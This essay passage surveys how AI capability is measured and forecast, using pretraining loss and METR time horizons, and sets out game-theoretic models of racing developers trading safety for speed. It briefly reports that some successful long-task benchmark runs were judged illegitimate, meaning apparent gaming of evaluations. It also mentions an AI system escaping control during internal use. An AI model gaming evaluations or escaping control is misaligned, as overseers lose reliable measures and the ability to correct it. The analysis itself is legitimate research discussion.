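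Long tasks magnify small improvements too. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. On a chart of finished jobs, this improvement looks sudden, even if the reliability of each step had been rising gradually for years.

### Compute spent after pre-training

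The formula covers only pre-training. Developers now also raise capability through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems during post-training, and by giving models more compute when they answer. *N* and *D* do not measure the compute used for either.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, so tracking loss alone would not have revealed the gap in their capability scores, which were 127 and 149. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning.

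In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted them for METR. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Yet two broad capability indices showed no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which would affect the indices but not the loss.

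The acceleration may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, extending the new slope into 2027 would be a mistake. OpenAI's loss figures alone cannot confirm or rule out this explanation because they only measure how fast the loss fell.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, still makes a good case for watching the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques make use of the intelligence this produces. On this view, o3 drew out ability that GPT-4o's pre-training had already created. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December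 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But he adds that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, so developers can't use it to predict what the finished model will do.

### Measuring capability in hours of human work

METR measures capability more directly, by what it calls a time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Skilled people first do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each model, in essence

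probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for a task and *k* sets how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which models usually finish much sooner. A model's chance of success varies among tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Requiring more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

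Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

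METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could really be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. Tenfold increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

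### Why the target keeps moving

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly all of it. METR estimates a model's time horizon from the tasks the model fails, so when there are few failures, the estimate has almost no upper limit. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR has therefore had to keep extending its test. In January, METR (2026) enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a review that judged at least 16% of successful runs on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

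In November METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, which revealed a weakness the old tests could not have shown. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because of how developers train them, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Still, the newest models come close to METR's standard for designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it.

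When models saturate a test, the apparent end point moves. While no model can do a day's programming, that looks like a reasonable end point. Once models can do it, evaluators write harder tests, which expose other weaknesses, and people start to treat those as what really remains to be done. Opus 4.6 probably passed the eight-hour mark in February 2026, and no developer took that as a reason to stop. The new tests are usually better than the old ones, but an end point defined by what current models fail at will keep moving for as long as they fail at something.

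### Are the trends good enough to plan by?

A frontier company's leader might reply that this matters little in practice. Loss has followed smooth curves over an enormous range, and Hoffmann and colleagues predicted a model's advantage before anyone had trained it. Time horizons have also grown roughly exponentially since 2019. A company can know that it should order chips, and that its safety team should expect models to handle tasks several times longer next year, without a list of future abilities.

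This view has a mixed record in published forecasts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments in early 2025 for an eight-hour horizon by that August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The scenario *AI 2027* included a curve that rose faster than an exponential, and a commenter on tdo's page read it as showing four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes in August, so reaching four hours would have required a nearly tenfold increase in four months.

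In 2026 the error was in the opposite direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January forecast. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she suspected that growth had sped up, so her central guess was 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Within weeks Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and by November the best models were at about 40, the top of her range. The old trend would not have reached 40 hours until the summer of 2027. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, which may make the trend even less reliable.

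Performance on real work is harder to forecast than performance on benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have measured the length of task their models can complete, called the time horizon, on work inside the companies, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these internal horizons with ones extrapolated from capability scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on the wrong data. That goes a little too far, because a short horizon can still double quickly. But he also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

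The trends are good enough for a developer to decide whether to pay for another training run. An error of one doubling barely changes that decision, since the next model will almost certainly be better and a rival is probably training one too. A safety team has less room for error. If it had used the old trend to schedule its tests for week-long tasks, it would have been at least eight months late.

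## Models of a race with a known end point and a prize for arriving first

Most formal models of the race assume a known end point, although developers have not agreed on one. In these models, the first developer to build the decisive AI wins the prize and the race ends. This assumption lets researchers calculate how much safety a developer would give up to arrive first, and how this depends on its lead, the number of competitors and what they know about each other.

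### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

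A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it minds a rival winning. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that every team can see every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. The second team can overtake only by setting its own safety just below *s* − *D*, where *s* is the leader's safety. It would then win, and winning would be worth about *s* − *D* to it, since that is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. So overtaking does not pay as long as

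*s* − *D* ≤ *s* × (1 − *e*)

Subtracting *s* from both sides gives *s* × *e* ≤ *D*, or *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or *s* = 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

A lead of *D* = 0.2 is a fifth of the speed a team gives up for complete safety. With that lead and *e* = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving the second team a reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* = 0.4, the limit is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. The second team could then overtake with a safety level of about 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it. It gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If *e* is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

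Halving the enmity therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead. In November 2026 the two best American models were about four months apart. If complete precautions delayed a developer by a year (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), the lead, *D*, would be a third, and a leader with a fully hostile rival could reach a third of complete safety without losing its lead.

### More teams, and what they know about each other

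Each team's capability in this model is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. With *n* teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(*n* + 1). An extra team narrows that gap, which leaves the leader less room to take safety precautions and still win.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to fully hostile teams with µ = 2. It shows the chance of disaster.

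| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

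The increase from the top row to the bottom is more surprising, because knowledge usually helps people make better decisions. In the two-team case, teams that know nothing take complete precautions, because cutting corners would improve their odds of winning too little to justify the risk. Once they can see each other's capabilities, teams that are far apart can't become any safer than before, but teams that are nearly level know that a small cut in safety will decide the race, so the leader must cut its safety almost to nothing to stay in front.

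This result depends heavily on the assumption that the developer with even the slightest lead is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* drops that assumption and lets luck affect the outcome. In its model, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, which can outweigh the corner-cutting by rivals who learn that they are close. This model is closer to AI research, where an expensive experiment may fail. But the leading American companies can see from published test scores that they are close, which is the dangerous case in either model.

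This haste also hurts the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calculates a team's expected payoff before it knows how capable it will be. With two fully hostile teams, each team's expected payoff is half of the winner's average safety level, which is 0.5 if the winner always takes complete precautions and 0.29 if the chance of disaster is 42%. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each team would do better if both were careful.

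### Why a follower might give up, or not

The losing team in *Racing to the Precipice* has no reason to leave the race, because staying in costs it nothing. Economists who study patent races usually assume that research costs money every day, so a team that is behind can save money by quitting.

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that even a tiny head start can end the competition. In their first example, two firms would both lose money if they kept going until one of them made the discovery. The firm that started first always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile whatever its rival does. The follower can foresee that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once, even if its chance of making the discovery was nearly as good.

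The follower stays in if it has some prospect of taking the lead, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. This could happen if research has two stages and the firm that is behind finishes the first stage before its rival, or if each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay, so that the follower can catch up before the leader reacts. Close rivals then compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out. Harris and Vickers (1987) similarly found in *Racing with Uncertainty* that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap closes.

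Leapfrogging is common at the AI frontier, so patent-race theory predicts intense competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests that a large lead might reduce it. The theory also gives a reason to welcome openness about progress, because in the 1983 model, the sooner firms can see each other's work, the more likely the follower is to lose hope of catching up and leave the race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, however, the follower gains nothing by leaving, so knowing about rivals' progress can lead to lower safety.

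An AI developer that quits the race saves its research budget but stays exposed to a disaster caused by another developer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. In the model, once there are enough firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that the firms would suffer in a catastrophe whether they took part or not, so they "may as well participate" and hope to win. This would explain how a company can sincerely call the race dangerous and ask for regulation while still spending billions on the next model.

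### Adding months to the model

In these models, each developer makes a single choice about how many corners to cut on safety. But learning to control an AI system takes time, however much a developer spends. The economist Gan (2026) includes that time in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which follows three developers through a final stretch of AI development, from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

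Each developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, in shares of 50%, 5% and 45% at full speed. Total compute doubles every six months, but research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so the extra compute doubles its pace once a year. Gan also assumes that better models make research ten times as productive by the end. At full speed the whole stretch takes 18 months, with the first half of the gain in capability taking about 15 months and the second half about three.

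Now suppose that a developer halves its research share to 25%. The pace at any given level of compute and capability falls to 1/√2 of what it was, or 71%. The arrival time *T*, in months, follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

where *x* is the research share in percent. For *x* = 25, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.414 × 1.828, or 3.586. Since 3.586 is 2 to the power 1.842, *T* is 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays arrival by only about four months, because the slower developer does more of its work later, when it has more compute.

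Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from having a model of a certain capability in use, and this part adds up with every month. The other part comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it adds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard = (danger from having the model + danger per gain × pace of gains) × *e*^(−*S*)

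Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

A developer that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge matters more than the longer exposure to risk. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only prolong that exposure, and neither racing nor coordinated developers would choose to do it.

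A catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all three. If they survive, each has a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. If all three arrive together, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize. A developer that arrives a year before the other two has a 55% chance.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan compares two cases. Developers either each choose their own research share or follow a common rule that sets one share for all of them to maximise their joint profits. The table also shows what happens when Gan removes one of the two causes of racing.

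| | Research share | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |

If compute kept doubling every six months, it would grow nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months. A research share of 0.06%, though it looks like a complete stop, would by then be more compute than a racing developer used for research at the start. The 69-month figure depends on that growth continuing throughout. A one-year delay, which is easier to imagine a government imposing, achieves much less.

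The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months and the three companies, from *How to pace the US frontier*, in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project offered these figures "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed the 50% research share, and adjusted the advantage of arriving early until racing developers would choose it. All the numbers in the first row are therefore inputs to the model, and only the other rows are results. Even the benefit of delay comes from AI Futures Project's guess that strict risk limits might reduce the 75% to about 40%.

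If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a cut of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, Gan cannot reproduce a research share of 50%, because delay would prevent so little harm that developers would go faster than that even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of 5–10%. Those estimates should be lower than Gan's figure because they do not assume a full-speed race, but they show that the model's inputs are far from settled.

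Developers in Gan's model must also keep the same research share throughout, although three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. The AI Futures Project objects to fixed shares as policy for a related reason. Most of the extra time from a fixed share comes while models are still fairly weak, but extra time is more useful later, when the risks are higher and stronger models can help with safety research.

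### The prize or the shared danger

The three developers in Gan's model race because they are competing for a prize and because speeding up adds danger for all three, while the developer that speeds up counts only its own loss.

In the baseline, arriving a month earlier raises a developer's expected payoff by 2.75%. Getting money sooner accounts for only 0.25 percentage points of this, and better odds of winning the prize account for the other 2.5. The developer therefore speeds up until the added danger lowers its expected payoff by 2.75% for each month saved. At that point, the three developers together lose about 8.3% per month saved. Under a common rule, no developer gains on the others, so they stop speeding up when the group's total loss per month saved reaches 0.25%, about a thirty-third as much.

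Removing the contest by making the prize independent of speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's share depends on the order because the two causes multiply each other. Averaging over both orders is therefore fairer than using the 91%, and it attributes 65% of the reduction to the contest, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

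Even with the same technology, research spending and the risk of catastrophe still depend heavily on beliefs about the prize. If a head start improved the odds of winning half as strongly, racing developers would put 8% of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it improved the odds twice as strongly, they would put all the compute not reserved for safety into research, and the chance would be 81%.

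### One careful developer, an accord on safety, and full openness

If one developer alone adopts the share of 0.06%, the other two slow down somewhat, from 50% to 35%. Each of them is now more likely to win the prize, so it gains less from a further head start. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The careful developer has made its own models much safer, but either of the other two can still ruin it, and it has given up most of its chance of the prize.

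Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a credible commitment by one firm to slow down. UChicago Harris reports that competitors in their model respond by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. Rivals in Gan's model also slow down when one developer restrains itself this much, so the disagreement is mostly about how much that achieves. In Gan's model, the careful developer would gain by breaking its promise.

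The White House accord of September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so Gan expects the race to be as fast as before. The accord could still reduce the danger if audits led companies to do more safety work. If every developer raised the safety share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The developers would offset part of the gain by putting 75% of their compute into research, leaving less for customers. If they also followed a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1%.

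This bleak view of the accord follows partly from how Gan built the model. Developers in the model do not choose their safety spending. They also place no value on revenue from customers, so they have little reason to keep serving customers with compute they could use for research. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their next training run. Gan also does not model how well the audits work. If an auditor could delay a dangerous release, the accord might affect speed after all.

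If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, all three slow down to the coordinated pace without a regulator. They work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and speed no longer helps anyone win the prize. Each developer's research moves the shared frontier, with its dangers, and brings everybody's arrival forward equally. The same research now brings a developer's own arrival forward by only a third as much as it did without sharing, and the developer weighs that smaller gain against its share of the added danger, which is the same comparison as under the common rule.

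This is consistent with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that teams become more reckless when they can see that they are level. Those teams can still win by cutting corners, whereas under full openness a developer that cuts corners also advances its rivals.

The result holds only if developers publish everything immediately. If they publish late or keep some research private, getting ahead becomes possible again. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings. The danger it covers is developers losing control of their AI, not what terrorists or criminals might do with published research. The result is therefore a poor argument for releasing every AI model today. It is better evidence that the chance to get ahead drives the race, and that anything that shortens a lead or makes it less valuable should slow the race.

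### Does having fewer competitors help?

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found that when firms have more rivals, each spends less on research because it is less likely to win, but together they make the first discovery sooner. If the invention is dangerous, finding it sooner may not be an advantage.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model an industry with a fixed pool of resources and find that dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, each added developer brings its own compute, but the result is similar. Two developers put 11% of their compute into research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three put in 50%, with a 75% chance, and four or five put in the maximum of 95%, with an 81% chance.

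Going from three developers to two would thus reduce the danger about as much as raising every safety share to 25%. This assumes that the danger at any given research share does not increase with the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, its rivals may respond by doing less research, as in Loury's model, but the total danger still rises in all the cases Gan tried, which had one to five developers.

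Limiting computing power can backfire in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few enough firms, the extra resources also lower the risk, because the firms spend part of them on safety. Above the number of firms at which AGI has a negative expected value, extra resources raise the risk. A regulator who wanted to cap chips would therefore need to know whether the industry had more firms than that. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, because it could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

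### What changes if the danger does not stop

The basic calculation in *Racing to the Precipice* depends on an end point, because the formula *D*/*e* compares winning with losing for good. If the losing team could build its own AI six months later, losing would matter less, much as if enmity were lower, and the leader could choose more safety. But the world would then face a second risk from the loser's AI. Patent-race theory also depends on an end point. A follower quits because the leader will get the patent, and it would have less reason to quit if another prize came along every few months.

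Gan counts danger only until the developers reach the final capability, reasoning that a very capable AI that people still control could help make its successors safe. The 6% under the common rule is therefore the chance of a catastrophe before that point and does not include any danger afterward.

If the danger stops at the finish, speed also has a safety benefit. At the racing speed, a month's delay lowers the total hazard by 10.8 percentage points because developers know more, but raises it by 2.6 points because they are exposed for longer. If the whole stretch took nine months instead of 18, with the same overall chance of catastrophe, the increase from exposure would be 6.4 points, while the reduction from knowledge would barely change. The best safety argument for speed in any of these models is that a developer that hurries gets through the dangerous period sooner. If the danger continues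 after the finish, hurrying only brings developers to the most dangerous AI models sooner and with less knowledge.

Other results do not depend on the danger ending. A developer that profits from being ahead and counts only its own losses has reason to go faster than the group would choose, even if each lead lasts only until the next model. One developer's restraint will also achieve less than a rule for everybody if the others keep building. Accordingly, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model a race with no end point, in which the danger ends only when every firm has stopped.

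## Models of a race with no end point or an unknown one

If nobody knows which round of a race will be the last, the threat of retaliation can keep developers careful even if they want only profit and no regulator oversees them. But the threat works only under certain conditions, which a race towards AGI may not meet.

### The threat of retaliation

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets 3 if both are careful (the reward, *R*), 1 if both go fast (the punishment, *P*) and 5 if it alone goes fast (the temptation, *T*). Suppose that after every round, another follows with probability *d*, and that each developer is careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast forever.

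Staying careful is worth

*R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *d*)

Going fast brings *T* once and *P* in every later round, so staying careful is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so *d* must be at least 0.5. A game with *d* = 0.5 lasts only two rounds on average. At *d* = 0.8, staying careful is worth 15 and going fast is worth 9.

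In a stag hunt, *T* is smaller than *R*, so the right-hand side is negative and any *d* satisfies the inequality. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same payoff notation to argue that a nuclear arms race is a prisoner's dilemma and the AI race is not. If that is right, sustaining caution requires less of a threat than this calculation implies.

The threat no longer works if both developers know which round is the last, because neither has a future to protect in that round and both go fast. Both can foresee this in the round before, when caution can no longer earn any reward, so they go fast then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so a race known to last exactly ten rounds has no careful rounds. A race with a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round also lasts ten rounds on average, but there *d* is 0.9 and both developers can stay careful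 throughout. Researchers who stage such races in the laboratory may hide the ending for this reason. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the race runs for at least five rounds and then stops with probability 0.2 after each one, so no player knows that a round is the last.

An unclear end can thus help cooperation, but a large final prize can undo it. Suppose that a developer that goes fast alone wins an extra prize of *B* and ends the race on the spot. Its rival never gets to retaliate, and caution pays only if

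3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *B*

The average number of rounds is 1/(1 − *d*), so a prize of 10 requires an average of five rounds, and a prize of 100 requires 35.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If a rival needs *n* rounds to notice that a developer has gone fast, the developer collects *T* for *n* rounds instead of one, and the condition becomes *d*^*n* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). If a round lasts three months and *d* is 0.8, detection within nine months meets the condition, because 0.8³ is 0.51, but detection that takes a year does not, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41.

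Meeting the condition makes caution possible but does not guarantee it. If each developer expects the other to go fast forever, going fast is the best reply at every *d*. Because *d* is a belief about the time left, a developer that becomes convinced the end is near may stop being careful even if nothing else has changed.

### A race against a safety threshold

Real developers set a speed and can change it at any time, rather than making one choice per round. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold themselves to a safe speed. The race in their model has no finish or final prize, and each firm earns profits for as long as there is no disaster.

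Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability *A* is the total of its past speeds. Firm *i*, whose rival is firm *j*, earns profit at the rate

exp(*αA_i* − *βA_j*), with *α* > *β* > 0

A firm's profit rises at rate *α* with its own progress and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. When both advance together, each firm's profit rises at the net rate *α* − *β*.

Meanwhile a safety threshold *X* rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. It stands for the state of alignment research, for example, or for how well prepared institutions are. Let *D* be the more capable firm's lead over that threshold. The hazard is

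*λ*(*D*) = 0 when *D* ≤ 0, and *λ*₀ + *φ*(*D*) when *D* > 0

where *φ* starts at zero and never falls as *D* grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Two firms that advance at speed *g* along the threshold run no risk, and Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

The comparison is easiest when the hazard above the threshold is a constant *λ*. Let both firms start level with the threshold, and let *r* be the rate at which they discount future money. As a multiple of current annual profit, the two courses are worth

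pacing together: 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing together: 1/(*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*))

The firms prefer to pace when the hazard *λ* is larger than (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth that both give up by pacing.

With the invented values *α* = 0.3 a year, *β* = 0.2, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.15, the firms prefer pacing if the hazard is above 5% a year.

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Which course is stable |
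|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 11.1 | 10 | Racing only |
| 10% a year | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | 4 | 10 | Pacing only |

The last column follows from Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, which has two cutoffs. With a constant hazard, the lower cutoff comes from the comparison just made and equals (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 5% here. Below it, permanent pacing cannot last because either firm gains by breaking away. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, or 15% here, determines whether a firm would slow down while its rival keeps racing. The rival's progress harms the firm equally whether or not it slows down, so *β* drops out, and the firm weighs the danger against all the growth it would lose by slowing down alone. Above 15%, a leader prefers to spend some time safely on the threshold even though its rival is catching up, so racing is no longer stable. If the hazard rises with distance,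 the same cutoffs apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something close to a stag hunt. Both would rather pace, but a firm that slows down alone loses its lead and gains only temporary safety. One way to sustain pacing there is the rule from the repeated game, under which both firms pace until one stops, then both race forever. The condition on *d* no longer applies because each firm sees the other's speed at once. A firm that cheats has no time to collect the temptation payoff, so the rule works as long as both firms do better by pacing than by racing.

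This result is hopeful for anyone who doubts that companies can restrain themselves, but at a hazard of 4% a year both firms are willing to race, even though racing then has a better-than-even chance of ending in disaster within about 17 years. They are willing because they heavily discount profits that far ahead and count the disaster only as an end to those profits.

Firms also have less reason to pace if they start late. Suppose the hazard is 10% but the firms are already above the threshold and would have to pause until safety caught up. During the pause they would lose growth and still be exposed to the danger. With the invented numbers, they prefer to pause only if it would take less than about 3.2 years. If safety would take longer to catch up, two firms that would have paced from the beginning keep racing.

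Faster safety progress helps in this model. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, because firms that can advance quickly without danger gain less by going faster still. If the hazard rises with distance, patience also helps, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

### When rivals cannot see each other's models

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can race unseen during this lag, and by the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) that the rival cannot close.

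With a constant hazard, the value of secretly breaking away works out as

1/*k* − (1/*k* − *V*) × *e*^(−*kL*), where *k* = *r* + *λ* − *α* + *gβ*

and *V* is the value of racing together. With the same invented numbers and a hazard of 6%, *k* is 0.01 and *V* is 9.09. Breaking away is then worth 10, the same as pacing, when *L* is about one year. Any longer lag makes pacing unsustainable. At a hazard of 5.5% the limit is six months, and at 10% it is nearly six years. So secrecy does most harm where firms only slightly prefer pacing. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because each firm would pace whatever the other did.

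Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Their calculation probably understates the case for such commitments, because in their model a capability creates danger only once the firm deploys it. If an AI system can also escape control during internal use, a hidden race is dangerous before anyone outside could notice it.

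Openness looks less helpful in models of a race for one prize, in which teams that find out they are level cut safety to almost nothing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, helps to explain when that happens. Two states compete, and each has a score *k*, calculated as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. State 1 wins with probability

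*e*^(*mk*₁)/(*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1 and 77% of the time when *m* is 6. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which *m* is infinite.

Here too, states are usually safest when they do not know even their own capability. Whether it is safer for them to know both capabilities or only their own depends on *m*. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where rivals are almost fully hostile, knowing both is safer when *m* is below about 6, and knowing only their own is safer above that. When *m* is low, a state gains little by skimping on safety, even if it sees that its rival is close.

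Doubt about how research turns into victory makes a race safer, but it may fade as the end point becomes clearer. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and the United States then spent heavily on building one.

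Their results on openness conflict less with those of Fudenberg and Koh than they seem to. In a single contest, a developer can use news about its rival only to adjust how many corners it cuts. In a race that continues, it can also reward restraint and punish cheating, and it needs the news to do either.

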